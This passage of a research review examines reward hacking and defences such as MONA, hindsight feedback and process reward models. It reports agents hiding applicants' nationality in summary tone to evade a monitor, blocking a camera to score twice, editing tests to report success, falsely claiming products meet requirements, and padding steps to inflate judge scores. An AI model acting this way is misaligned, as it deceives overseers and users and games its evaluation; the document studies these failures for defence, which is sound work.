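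Over five runs of each method, the MONA agents reached roughly 0.4 and the ordinary agents went well above that. The monitor caught neither, and its average penalty stayed below 0.002. To confirm the cause, the researchers swapped only the nationality in each application, keeping the label the same. This sharply lowered the ordinary agents' scores but barely changed those of the MONA agents.

The ordinary agent encoded the applicant's nationality in the tone of its summaries. One applicant was a teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113. Her summary mentioned a "very low debt-to-income ratio" when the application listed her as Welsh, but "very little disposable income" when it listed her as English. In other summaries, the agent cast doubt on an applicant by emphasizing missing information, such as a credit history.

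An appendix examines whether this hack takes two steps by comparing the agent's decisions with those of an untrained copy of the model given the agent's summaries. Early in ordinary training, the agent had only a small advantage over the copy, so it was mostly exploiting the way any reader reacts to a gloomy summary. The advantage grew as training continued, which suggests that the agent was learning to write and read a code of its own.

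This result also bears on approval hacking, but only on one form of it. The ordinary agent writes a summary that looks neutral to the monitor but isn't, because this leads to a better decision score. MONA removes that motive. An agent could still have a motive to fool the judge to raise the current step's own score, but this hardly arose here because an honest summary already satisfied the monitor.

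### Camera Dropbox

The third environment is a gridworld, a simple simulation on a board of squares, here 4×4. It has two boxes, and the agent has to push one into a hole in the bottom left corner. A camera at the other end of the bottom row points at the hole, and the episode ends when the camera detects a box going in. The agent earns 1 point for each box in the hole and loses 0.01 for each move. The designers want only one box in the hole, but an agent that first blocks the camera's view with one box can score with both.

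Approval in this environment comes from a program that works out the best way to do the intended task, in which a second box would bring a one-point penalty, and rates each move by how much it helps. The judge therefore has perfect foresight unless the researchers add noise.

In the main experiment, the researchers calculated the best policy exactly for each setting. They also trained neural networks with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, ten times for each method. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final rates from the data they released. The ordinary agents hacked in 91.5 percent of episodes and did the intended task in 7.7 percent, while the MONA agents never hacked and did the intended task in 99.9 percent. These figures confirm what the released data contain, but they do not come from an independent rerun of the training.

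An agent might avoid a hack only because it never tried it. To rule this out, Farquhar and colleagues started MONA training from a policy that always blocked the camera. The agent stopped blocking the camera and learned the intended behavior in about as many steps as an agent starting from scratch.

They also tried removing the approval altogether. The agent then needed to look further ahead to solve the task at all, but it avoided hacking better than an agent with very noisy approval. This suggests that the short horizon provided most of the safety in this environment and that approval mainly helped the agent do the task well.

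A further environment gave no clear result. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the researchers expected ordinary training to teach them to collude by taking turns to win at a very low price. The agents did try schemes of this kind, including one where an opening bid of 0.0001 or 0.01 signaled whether the bidder's limit was high or low. But they always went back to bidding up to their limits, as they did under MONA. The researchers attribute this to the learning setup, which had longer episodes and two agents changing at once. MONA can only show an advantage where ordinary training finds the hack, as it does in the three published environments.

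### Approval from a frozen model

In all these experiments, the judge scored a step without seeing its outcome. Farquhar and colleagues also tested approval based on consequences, which they call grounded approval. They kept the one-step training in the loan environment but changed how the summary was scored. A frozen model, whose weights never change, read the summary and made the loan decision. The reward for that decision became the approval for the summary.

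Hacking returned even in this setup, which looks fairly safe because the agent cannot develop a private code with its later self. A different model makes the decision, and it never adapts to the agent. But the agent learned to express nationality through the sentiment of its summaries, and the frozen model responded to the sentiment. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, they found that the decisions depended on them.

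Training found the tone that produced the rewarded decision. This only required the frozen model to react to tone as an ordinary reader would, not to cooperate. The later outcome influenced training through the score, as in the last row of the earlier two-step example.

### From prediction to observed results

Farquhar and colleagues describe six ways to construct approval. The table lists them in roughly decreasing order of safety.

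| How the judge arrives at a score | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Imagines completing the task personally, and asks whether the action would help | Rejects plans that the judge could not carry out |
| Predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on | Misses good actions whose value the judge cannot see |
| Asks a stronger forecaster, such as a prediction market or a research team | The forecaster may foresee a high reward without mentioning that it comes from a hack |
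| Completes the task, in a simulator or in reality, and scores the result | The agent can nudge the judge into completing a hack unawares |
| Has the agent complete the task in a simulator, and scores the result | Rewards any hack that works in the simulator |
| Has the agent complete the task in reality, and passes back the final reward | Identical to ordinary reinforcement learning |

The main experiments used the judge's own prediction of how useful an action would be, which the researchers expect to be the right choice in many cases. This is less restrictive than asking judges to imagine finishing the job themselves, because people can often recognize a good plan that they could not have produced or executed. The experiment with the frozen model shows the weakness described in the fourth row.

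The prediction market is a less obvious danger. In the loan environment, traders might notice that the summaries contain hidden information about nationality and correctly bet on a high reward. The judge would then see a favorable forecast and approve the summary without learning why the traders expected a high reward. A forecaster who explains the reasons would be more useful here than one who is only accurate.

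Because training can take place offline, a developer could spend weeks researching a single action before scoring it. The agent can also explain its proposal, although a persuasive explanation gives it another way to mislead the judge within the step. But MONA excludes several automatic methods of labeling steps because they base the labels on how attempts turned out.

The ordering rests mostly on argument. Farquhar and colleagues tested only a few of these constructions and left it to later work to find out which best balances safety and originality in a realistic setting.

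### A learned judge in the gridworld

A program can calculate perfect foresight on a 4×4 board, but a real overseer will have to use something less reliable. In March 2026, Heath made a start on this by replacing the perfect approval in Camera Dropbox with a learned one. Heath trained two simple classifiers on moves sampled from past episodes. One estimated the probability that a move led to the intended behavior, and the other estimated the probability that it led to a hack. The approval for a move was the difference between these probabilities.

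In the best run with a learned judge, the agent never hacked, but it did the intended task in only 11.9 percent of episodes, against 99.9 percent with perfect approval. Heath calls this under-optimization, which is a likely explanation because training was so short. This run lasted 1,536 steps, and none of the pilot runs exceeded 3,072, while the original PPO runs lasted about a million. Most of Heath's settings also had only one run.

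The zero is therefore very weak evidence of safety, since an agent that can hardly push one box into the hole has few chances to push in a second. The gap between 11.9 and 99.9 percent doesn't measure the effect of an imperfect judge either, because the 99.9 percent comes from training several hundred times as long. A fair comparison would train an agent with perfect approval for the same 1,536 steps. Heath acknowledges that longer training might bring back either competence or hacking. The pilot does provide working public code for running that test.

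Heath's judge also had help that MONA is not supposed to need. Someone must be able to recognize a hack before they can train a classifier on hacked behavior, and MONA's main attraction is that it should work even when nobody can recognize the hack.

### The case for showing judges the consequences

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue for almost the opposite rule. They think one cause of reward hacking is asking people to rate an AI's advice before they know how it turned out. The person has to predict whether the advice will work, and the advice itself influences that prediction. A shopping assistant can therefore get a better rating by making the customer too optimistic.

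Their argument compares two averages of the same quantity, the benefit U(s) that the user will get if the true state of the world is s:

- the foresight value averages U(s) over the states the user believes in after the conversation;
- the hindsight value averages U(s) over states drawn from a world model, a predictor that has not read the conversation.

The assistant can raise the foresight value by changing what the user believes, but it has no such influence over the world model. Even if the world model is inaccurate, the assistant gains nothing by trying to make it less accurate.

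Waiting for real consequences would be slow, and sometimes unethical, so Liang and colleagues simulate them. In their main environment, a simulated customer wants a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. Only the assistant can see the product details. After the conversation, the customer decides what to buy, learns whether the product meets the requirement, and then rates the assistant. During training, a larger language model, Llama 3.1 70B, acts as both the customer and the world model.

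The true utility of a purchase was 0 if the customer bought nothing, −1 if the product failed the requirement, and otherwise the lowest price at which the requirement could be met divided by the price the customer paid. When the assistant was trained on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose during training while true utility fell below zero. In one example, this assistant falsely claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution, while the assistant trained with hindsight said that none did.

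Liang and colleagues then tested two trained assistants on 200 people recruited online, who chose products using answers that the assistants had generated beforehand.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome, from 1 to 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome, from 1 to 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
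| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

People liked the two assistants about equally until they learned what they had bought. This is strong evidence that hindsight reduces approval hacking in this kind of task. The benefit was much smaller on a separate sycophancy benchmark, where the original model gave sycophantic answers at a rate of 0.685, compared with 0.700 after training on immediate ratings and 0.667 after training on hindsight. Liang and colleagues also say a simple simulation may be inadequate for processes with many stages.

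### Why the two proposals conflict

MONA hides consequences from the judge so that the agent cannot benefit from manipulating them, while hindsight feedback reveals them to stop the agent from benefiting by misdescribing them. Farquhar and colleagues classify sycophancy as a single-step hack and cite their experiment with the frozen model as a case where hindsight feedback fails. For future superhuman systems, they prefer foresight together with other methods for catching single-step hacks, such as giving human judges AI assistance.

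The experiments' results are compatible because they involve different kinds of outcomes. Nothing the shopping assistant writes can change whether a television has 8K resolution, and the utility score roughly measures what a customer wants. In the loan environment, the outcome score rewards discrimination, and the agent's wording affects the decision being scored. A judge who approves whatever leads to a high score there will therefore teach the agent to discriminate.

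Showing the judge an outcome is therefore fairly safe if the outcome measures the right thing and the agent cannot alter it, but dangerous otherwise.

A developer could try to get both benefits by simulating only the consequences that the agent cannot corrupt. For the shopping assistant, this would mean showing the judge the product's specifications but not the customer's reported happiness. Farquhar and colleagues also note that a simulator gives the agent no incentive to exploit features of the real world that the simulator leaves out. But the developer would have to know in advance which outcomes the agent could manipulate. That is manageable for an agent shopping for televisions, but much harder for one with broad access to computers and people, where undetected tampering is the main worry.

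### Choosing the step size and the horizon

A developer using MONA has to choose the step size, which is how much the agent may do between one score and the next. Many tasks have a natural step, such as one turn of a conversation or one request to a website. MONA only discourages hacks that span several steps, so it does not work on a hack that fits within one large step. In the coding environment, for instance, the agent writes its entire program in one step, which is all it needs for the cheat with memorized outputs mentioned earlier.

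Farquhar and colleagues recommend the largest step that the judge can still evaluate accurately, provided it is safely smaller than any single step that could do unacceptable damage. In the program repair described at the start, one step might be a change to a single function. If a step also covered editing the test folder and running the tests, the agent could tamper and collect the reward before anyone scored the step. A safe step may be quite long for a weak agent, but it may have to be very short for a strongly superhuman one, and nobody knows how short.

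Very small steps cause other problems because the judge has more of them to score and each one reveals less of the agent's purpose. A reviewer can assess a proposed change to a function on its merits, but has to guess the plan behind a single mouse click to rate it.

The optimization horizon is a separate choice. It sets how many steps of later reward count toward the current action. MONA in its basic form counts none, and ordinary training counts all of them. In between, Farquhar and colleagues define M-step myopia, in which the action at step t maximizes the expected value of

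rᴵ(sₜ, aₜ) + γ rᴵ(sₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁) + … + γᴹ rᴵ(sₜ₊ₘ, aₜ₊ₘ) + rᴬ(sₜ₊ₘ₊₁, aₜ₊ₘ₊₁)

The agent gets the actual rewards for the current step and the next M steps, and the judge's approval replaces all later rewards. Rewards beyond this cutoff have no influence on the agent, whereas a lower discount factor γ would only reduce their influence.

Camera Dropbox shows the tradeoff in choosing a horizon. With perfect approval, an agent with the shortest horizon does the intended task, and longer horizons make it more likely to block the camera. With noisy approval, an agent with the shortest horizon often cannot solve the task. A somewhat longer horizon lets real rewards make up for the judge's mistakes, so the agent can perform well without hacking. At still longer horizons, the agent can learn to block the camera.

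The range of safe horizons depends on how long the hack takes. One variation used semi-transparent boxes, so the agent needed one, two or three to block the camera. The more boxes it needed, the longer the horizon could be before hacking appeared. Real developers do not know the length of the shortest hack, so they would have to guess conservatively.

Intermediate horizons also create a feedback loop that the one-step version avoids. Rewards a few steps ahead shape how the agent will behave at those steps, and that behavior affects the score of the current action. Farquhar and colleagues find the loop's effect hard to predict, though they expect it to be milder than that of optimizing for the whole task.

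### How far the results carry over

Both language-model environments have only two steps, and the researchers designed all three environments to make a hack profitable and easy to observe. The starting model also matters. In early versions of the coding task, the model rarely tried to hack, and both kinds of training produced safe agents.

In the coding experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash had already been trained so much on similar problems that more training would not have improved it. To leave room for improvement, the researchers told it in the prompt that it was a "bad programmer" who should write an incorrect solution. They think this prompt affects exploration and learning in subtle ways.

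The prompt weakens the evidence on competence more than the evidence on hacking. Farquhar and colleagues report that without the prompt, ordinary agents still learn the hack and MONA agents still do not, but the MONA agents learn nothing new. Their progress on held-out tests with the prompt may therefore come largely from recovering skills that the prompt had suppressed, so it does not prove that MONA can teach a model to program.

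Later work suggests that the underlying failure also occurs with larger agents outside these small environments. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 systems programming tasks, ranging from a parser for a common data format to a complete operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, but not the tests that combined those features as real use would. Every frontier agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but scores on the hidden tests were lower, and the gap was larger for smaller models. The MONA coding task showed the same pattern of high measured scores and weaker real performance. But the agents in *SpecBench* had not written the visible tests, so the gap reflects tests that cover too little rather than an agent weakening its own evaluation.

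Outcome training can also make individual steps worse. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) scored each step of a multi-turn coding task while training a model only on the reward for the whole attempt. That reward rose by 0.331, while the average step score fell by 0.097. A step that looks poor by itself may be useful later, so the decline is not necessarily hacking. Still, the experiment shows that a developer who watches only the final result can miss a decline in the steps that lead to it.

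Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, come closest to testing a remedy. They trained language models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on text versions of older safety gridworlds. In one, the agent can take a shortcut across a hazardous square, and its visible score drops for this only if a supervisor is present. A hidden score always penalizes the shortcut. The 14-billion-parameter model reached about 40 points on the visible score and about 25 on the hidden one, in runs that ended before training fully converged.

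Çağatan and Zhao then tried a method that credits each step separately by comparing different actions taken from the same situation. The agents still learned the shortcut. Çağatan and Zhao attribute this to too little exploration, saying that the models found the shortcut immediately and never tried the safe route, so there was no good behavior to reinforce.

This is not evidence against MONA, because the credit for each step still came from the flawed reward and no judge predicted whether the step was a good idea. It does show a difficulty that MONA would share. In another of the gridworlds, a boat is supposed to complete laps, but the agent can collect reward by moving back and forth over a single marked square. The agent gets this reward immediately on each visit, so a short horizon would not remove the incentive. A judge would have to disapprove of the pointless move strongly enough to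 outweigh the reward, and the agent would have to try a better move at least occasionally for training to reinforce it.

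## How judges of reasoning steps are built, and what they improve

In the MONA experiments, a frozen language model or a simple program scored each step. Researchers studying mathematical reasoning in language models have trained process reward models specifically to score steps, and have measured how often they are right. Their results are mainly relevant to approval hacking, because a model solving a math problem has little chance to tamper with the outcome.

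### From a solution to a score

The developer first splits each solution into steps. Lightman and colleagues trained the model that wrote their solutions to put each step on its own line. Most models format their steps less consistently. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, found that splitting at blank lines broke some solutions into many fragments and others into a few long paragraphs. They had a language model move the breaks so that each step contained one complete piece of reasoning, and they dropped any solution whose final answer changed as a result.

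The developer then obtains a label y for each step, usually 1 for a good step and 0 for a bad one, and fine-tunes a language model to predict it. After reading the problem and the solution up to the end of step i, the model outputs a score rᵢ between 0 and 1. Training maximizes the sum, over all steps, of

yᵢ log rᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − rᵢ)

This pushes the score toward 1 after good steps and toward 0 after bad ones.

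To compare whole solutions, the developer has to combine each solution's step scores into one. Lightman and colleagues multiplied them to estimate the probability that every step is correct. Other researchers take the lowest score, and the two rules can disagree. Suppose one solution has ten steps that score 0.95 each, and another has three steps at 0.99 and one at 0.7. The products are about 0.60 and 0.68, so multiplication ranks the second solution higher. The lowest scores are 0.95 and 0.7, so the minimum ranks the first higher. *Beyond Correctness* (2025), which used step scores to filter training data, got better results from the average than from the minimum or the sum. A single low score affects the average less than the minimum, and the average does not favor long solutions as the sum does.

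The most common use of a finished scorer is best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N solutions and the scorer picks one. A developer can also train the solution-writing model on the scores, and then it again matters whether later scores reinforce earlier steps. In one 2022 experiment, Uesato and colleagues treated each step as a separate episode. The model proposed 96 possible next steps, the scorer picked the best, and the model continued from there and later learned to imitate the chosen steps. As in MONA, no later score reinforced an earlier step. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, also gave a reward after every step, but they trained with PPO, which normally passes later rewards back to earlier steps.

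### Three sources of labels

Uesato and colleagues asked human annotators to find the first major mistake in each solution, meaning a step that contains incorrect information or that someone would have to undo to reach the right solution. All the steps before it counted as correct and the rest as incorrect. This produced 9,856 labels from 1,560 solutions. Lightman and colleagues later collected about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions, published as PRM800K. In most of the data, their labelers also stopped at the first mistake. Zheng and colleagues explain that later steps are hard to label because a solution may wrongly find that x = 2 and then apply the rules of algebra perfectly to the wrong number.

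Finding the first error in a solution is difficult even for experts. The annotators for *ProcessBench* had doctoral-level training in mathematics and could consult a reference solution. Zheng and colleagues kept a solution only if three of at most five annotators agreed on the first error, and they discarded the rest, about 30 percent. The first three annotators had agreed on only 47.8 percent of the flawed solutions kept from the hardest problem set.

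Wang and colleagues avoided human labels by defining the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. A second model, the completer, finishes the solution N times from that step, and a program checks the final answer of each continuation, called a rollout. The hard label for a step is 1 if at least one rollout reaches the correct answer, and the soft label is the share of rollouts that do. Rollouts take a lot of computing, but Wang and colleagues say they cost much less than human annotation.

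**A language model as judge.** A developer can also ask a language model to read a solution and mark each step. These labels don't have to depend on the final answer, but they can if the judge sees it. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) found that a judge shown the reference answer tended to pass flawed steps when the final answer was right.

### How a rollout marks a wrong step as good

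Consider an invented problem. Someone buys four boxes of six eggs and breaks three, and the task is to find how many are left. The answer is 21. A solution begins, "Four boxes hold 4 × 6 = 26 eggs", which is wrong. The completer continues from this line eight times:

| What the completer does | Rollouts | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Subtracts 3 from 26 | 5 | 23 |
| Notices the error and recalculates 24 | 2 | 21 |
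| Miscopies 26 as 24 | 1 | 21 |

Three of the eight rollouts reach 21, so the soft label is 3/8, or 0.375. The hard label is 1, the same as for a perfect step, although a person would mark the line as wrong.

More rollouts make the hard label worse in such cases. If the completer recovers from a particular mistake 10 percent of the time, the chance that at least one of N rollouts succeeds is 1 − 0.9ᴺ, which is 34 percent with four rollouts, 57 percent with eight and 81 percent with sixteen. When Wang and colleagues checked their labels against 160 steps they had annotated by hand, hard labels were 86 percent accurate with four rollouts and less accurate with more, which they attributed to false positives.

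The opposite error occurs when a problem is too hard for the completer. A correct step then gets a 0 if all eight rollouts fail. Rollout labels therefore depend on the completer's ability as well as on the step.

Wang and colleagues found that soft labels moved closer to human judgments as N grew. But in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) of Alibaba's Qwen team got clearly better scorers from hard labels once they had filtered out the noisiest data. They argue that a step is either correct or not, and that giving a correct step a soft label of, say, 0.6 blurs the difference.

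### Outcome supervision delivered step by step

A rollout label is an outcome score, even though each step gets its own label, because it comes entirely from final answers. Zhang and colleagues make a similar distinction for reasons unrelated to safety. In their terms, a process reward model judges whether the current step is correct, while a value model predicts the chance of eventual success from that point, so training on rollout labels produces a value model.

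In mathematics this mostly makes the labels noisier, but it would be dangerous with an agent that can alter its own evaluation. Suppose a developer used rollouts to label steps in the program repair task. All eight rollouts from the step "edit the test script so that it always reports success" end with a perfect test result, so its soft label is 1. Perhaps three of the eight rollouts from "log the file size before parsing" do, so its label is 0.375. A scorer trained on these labels learns to give tampering higher scores. Training each step only on its own score would not prevent this, just as it did not when Farquhar and colleagues based approval on a frozen model's decision.

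Other ways of scoring steps have the same limitation. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) describes a scorer that learns from outcome labels alone how to divide credit among the steps. In *GPRM* (2026), the scorer checks whether a step is valid, whether it serves the problem, and whether later steps make reasonable use of it. The model must therefore finish a solution before the scorer can judge any candidate step. This is harmless for algebra, but an agent that sends emails or changes servers would have to act before getting approval, unless the developer could simulate the rest of the task.

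### Two early comparisons

Uesato and colleagues made the first thorough comparison of process and outcome supervision in 2022, using a language model with 70 billion parameters. They started the outcome-trained model with five worked examples. It wrote many solutions to each problem, trained on those with the right final answer, and repeated the cycle. The process-trained model learned to imitate human-written solutions line by line, so this form of process supervision did not score the model's own steps.

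The outcome-trained and process-trained models gave wrong final answers at similar rates, 23.5 and 22.3 percent. But among solutions with correct answers, 19.8 percent from the outcome-trained model contained a wrong step, compared with 11.4 percent from the process-trained model. The exact rates of flawed reasoning are uncertain because raters often disagreed. They were 7.9 and 4.8 percent if both raters had to mark a mistake, and 31.7 and 18.0 percent if one was enough.

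Surprisingly, the outcome reward model, a scorer trained only on final answers, agreed with human step labels 85 percent of the time but with labels based on final answers only 77 percent of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing correct steps was easier for the model than computing the answer. Using this scorer to choose among the process-trained model's solutions cut the reasoning error from 11.4 to 4.4 percent, close to the 3.5 percent achieved with a scorer trained on step labels.

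Their warning about generalizing from mathematics applies here too. Outcome labels can teach a scorer to check steps only if bad steps usually spoil the outcome, and a scorer trained on users' reported satisfaction might learn to favor manipulation instead. The two kinds of label therefore agree least where process supervision would matter most for safety.

In 2023, Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison with a version of GPT-4, many more labels and MATH, a set of competition problems that was then difficult for language models. They mostly gave labelers solutions that had a wrong final answer but a high score from the current scorer, since the scorer had to be wrong about at least one step. In a smaller experiment, they estimated that choosing solutions this way made labeling about 2.6 times as data-efficient.

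The step-trained scorer picked a correct solution for 78.2 percent of 500 test problems, choosing from 1,860 attempts at each. The outcome-trained scorer did only slightly better than majority voting, which takes the most common answer. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the step-trained scorer was right 72.9 percent of the time, the outcome-trained scorer 63.8 percent and majority voting 61.3 percent.

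But the large scorers had trained on different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a controlled comparison. They trained small scorers on identical solutions, using the large step-trained scorer in place of human labelers. Step labels gave better results at every dataset size. Their explanation is that most attempts at a hard problem contain an error, so knowing where the error is helps far more than knowing that the attempt failed.

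They also think scale explains why Uesato and colleagues found so little difference in final answers. In their own data, a few step labels performed about as well as many outcome labels, and step labels performed better than outcome labels as they added more. This is good evidence that locating errors helps a scorer pick correct answers. But the controlled comparison relied on a model's labels, which may be more consistent than people's.

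### Right answers from wrong steps

*ProcessBench* shows more clearly how often wrong reasoning leads to a right answer. Zheng and colleagues collected 3,400 solutions by twelve open models to problems of varying difficulty, and experts marked the first error in each.

| Problem set | Level | Share of correct-answer solutions with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Grade school | 3.5% |
| MATH | Competition | 18.8% |
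| OlympiadBench | Olympiad | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH | Olympiad | 51.8% |

Uesato and colleagues used GSM8K, where wrong steps seldom lead to right answers. On Olympiad problems, wrong steps often lead to right answers, so even in mathematics, checking only the final answer rewards a lot of faulty reasoning.

Small models make such errors on easier tasks too. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on science, arithmetic and general knowledge questions. Between 50 and 69 percent of their correct answers came with flawed reasoning, though this figure depends on the cutoff the study chose for its own quality score. *GRACE* (2026), which covers reasoning about a supplied text, found that 49.5 percent of solutions with at least one unfaithful step still reached the right answer. In some of these, the model had used a memorized fact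 instead of the text, and in others it had made a mistake and then corrected it.

A self-corrected mistake is much less worrying than a false argument, and studies that separate the two find fewer serious failures. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) used a panel of models to check one model's solutions to a 2026 mathematics contest. Solutions with correct answers averaged 0.99 defects, of which 0.17 were fatal, while solutions with wrong answers averaged 2.31 fatal defects. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 24 solutions that had a correct answer and at least one reasoning error. In eight, the error was in an exploratory passage or the model repaired it. Seven had errors in side remarks, and seven had calculation errors that did not affect the conclusion. Only two lacked a valid argument for the answer.

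The high percentages therefore overstate how often a model has no good reason for its answer. They measure how much an answer check misses. That includes slips a model can make without any incentive to impress a judge, so the percentages are not rates of approval hacking either.

### Finding errors and picking answers

These hidden errors make scorers harder to evaluate. In best-of-N selection, a scorer gets full credit for choosing a solution with the right answer but wrong steps, and may lose credit for rejecting it. *ProcessBench* instead tests whether a scorer can find the first error or recognize that there is none. It reports an F1 score, the harmonic mean of the accuracy on flawed solutions and the accuracy on correct ones, so a scorer that approves everything gets 0.

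Zhang and colleagues used both tests to compare scorers that they had trained on labels from each of the three sources.

| Source of labels | Labeled solutions | Best-of-8 accuracy | F1 on *ProcessBench* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Language model as judge | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The three scorers rank in the opposite order on the two tests. Their differences in best-of-8 accuracy are too small to be very informative, and all three did worse than majority voting, which scored 66.2 percent. The differences in finding errors are large, and the scorer trained on human labels did best with less than a third of the data. The rollout-trained scorer was especially weak on Omni-MATH, where it located 12.1 percent of the errors and accepted only 54.4 percent of the correct solutions.

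The best way to combine step scores also depended on the labels. With human or judge labels, the product or minimum of the step scores worked better than the last step's score. With rollout labels, the last score worked best, as expected if each score predicts whether the final answer will be correct. Zhang and colleagues also found that four public scorers gave their lowest score to the final step in more than 40 percent of solutions, so in practice these scorers had drifted toward judging outcomes.

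Zhang and colleagues improved their own scorer by combining two sources. They kept a solution only when the rollouts and a language model judge agreed on the location of the error, which left about 40 percent of the data. The largest scorer they built this way had 72 billion parameters. They compared it with an outcome reward model of the same size:

| Scorer with 72 billion parameters | Best-of-8 accuracy | F1 on *ProcessBench* |
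|---|---|---|
| Trained on outcomes | 68.9% | 38.9 |
| Trained on filtered step labels | 69.3% | 78.3 |

Training on step labels helped scorers only a little in picking answers but a great deal in finding errors. The earlier finding that outcome-trained scorers learn to check steps therefore evidently does not carry over well to harder problems. When the answer was right but the reasoning was wrong, even the step-trained scorer found the error only 58.1 percent of the time on average, so its approval was weak evidence of sound reasoning in the cases that an answer check would miss.

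For an agent that can tamper, this filter would be safer than rollouts alone. If an action raised the measured score but the judge rejected it, the filter would remove the example from the training data instead of letting it receive a good label. But the scorer would not learn to reject the action, because it would not be trained on the example.

### Scorers that reason before they judge

The scorers described so far read a step and immediately output a number. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) describes newer, generative scorers that first write a critique of the step and then derive a score from it.

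An ordinary reasoning model can judge reasoning steps without further training, but not reliably. Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reward Models That Think*, found that changing a few words of the instructions could move the F1 score by 3 or 4 points. Some models started solving the problem themselves instead of checking the solution, and others repeated themselves until they reached the length limit.

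Khalifa and colleagues largely fixed this with a small amount of training. They had a reasoning model write analyses of solutions from PRM800K and kept 1,000 whose verdicts matched the human labels on every step. These analyses required only about 8,000 human labels. The resulting scorer beat a conventional one trained on all 712,000 labels by up to 8 points on *ProcessBench*. It also did 8 percent better on science questions and 4.5 percent better on programming problems, although its training had covered only mathematics.

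This gets much more use out of each human judgment, which matters if experts are scarce. But the filter checked only the verdicts against human labels, and Khalifa and colleagues acknowledge that faulty analyses may have got through. A scorer trained this way could learn to reach right verdicts for the wrong reasons.

Researchers disagree about how many human labels a scorer still needs. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) trains a scorer without any by distilling a language model's existing judgments. In the comparison in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), the Qwen scorer, trained on a large set of step labels, was still the best overall at finding errors, and a scorer trained on automatically generated pseudo-labels did very badly. General reasoning ability may matter more than either kind of label. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, OpenAI's o1-mini,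 which had no special training as a judge, scored 87.9 on *ProcessBench*, nearly ten points above their best scorer.

### Judging the actions of agents

An agent's actions are harder to label than lines of algebra, and its mistakes can be irreversible. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that developers who build scorers for agents have to estimate an action's value from eventual outcomes, because there is no clear standard for whether a single action is correct. Step labels then depend on outcomes in settings where tampering is possible. The paper's alternative is to have a program check each step against a declared specification. This requires no learned judge, but it can enforce only what the specification covers.

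*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) contains human labels for 8,509 steps by agents that search the web, call software tools or handle customer requests. Annotators marked each step as helpful, harmful or neutral. The neutral label covers reasonable exploration that achieves little, such as following a valid link to a page that no longer exists. Once an agent made a mistake, every later step that depended on it also counted as harmful until the agent corrected the mistake.

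The best of 20 language models labeled 81.6 percent of the steps correctly but identified the first error, or its absence, in only 65.8 percent of the attempts. Models released since then would probably do better. Even the best judges tested tended to approve too much, and they often mistook neutral steps for helpful ones. This bias makes it easier for an agent to earn approval for work that only looks useful.

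Step scores still helped in choosing among attempts at web research tasks. Fan and colleagues first selected the attempts that a model judged successful, then used the step scores to choose among them. This worked better than using the success judgment alone for all five models they tried, by 1.9 to 15 percentage points. But a high share of correct steps can be misleading by itself. The agent that completed the fewest tasks had a relatively high share of correct steps because it gave up early on difficult tasks and so had less time to make mistakes.

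Skill at judging mathematics does not transfer well to judging tool use. In *ToolPRMBench*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2026) gave scorers the history of a task and two possible next actions, one correct and one plausible but wrong. Many of the scorers trained for mathematics or web browsing, and many general open models, chose correctly less than 55 percent of the time, where guessing would get 50 percent. The three scorers that Li and colleagues trained on tool use did much better. On unfamiliar kinds of task, two of them lost 20.4 and 13.6 percent of their accuracy, while the third, trained with reinforcement learning, kept its gains.

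Judges in *AgentProcessBench* see the whole attempt, including what happened after each step, while those in *ToolPRMBench* see only what came before. Foresight approval has to work without seeing what happens next, as in *ToolPRMBench*. Fan and colleagues observe that the value of a neutral step often becomes clear only later, for instance when the agent uses or ignores the information it found. The accuracy figures in *AgentProcessBench* therefore probably overstate how well the same models could judge actions in advance.

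## How models game the approval of steps

Suppose a solution has four steps, and a judge correctly gives 1 to the three right steps and 0 to the wrong one. The average score is 0.75. If the model splits each right step into four smaller ones, the solution has twelve right steps and one wrong one, and the average rises to 12/13, or about 0.92. The mathematics is the same and the judge still scores every step correctly, so the extra reward comes from averaging the scores.

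Taking the lowest score would prevent this, because the wrong step keeps the minimum at 0 no matter how many right steps surround it. But a text that makes no claims has no wrong steps, so its lowest score is perfect. The table applies four rules to the same example, assuming the error comes early and the last step is right.

| Rule | Original solution | Right steps split in four | One sentence that claims nothing | What the rule invites |
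|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 3 | 12 | 1 | More of any step that scores well |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.92 | 1 | Padding with easy steps, or leaving out hard ones |
| Minimum | 0 | 0 | 1 | Avoiding any claim that could be wrong |
| Last step | 1 | 1 | 1 | A good ending, whatever comes before it |

Multiplying the scores has the same weakness as the minimum, and also favors fewer steps, because every score below 1 lowers the product.

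These flaws do limited harm in best-of-N selection, because the model that wrote the solutions wasn't trained to please the scorer. Training on the judge's scores makes the model produce more of whatever the judge overrates. A judge's accuracy on ordinary solutions is therefore a poor guide to how well it will work as a training signal.

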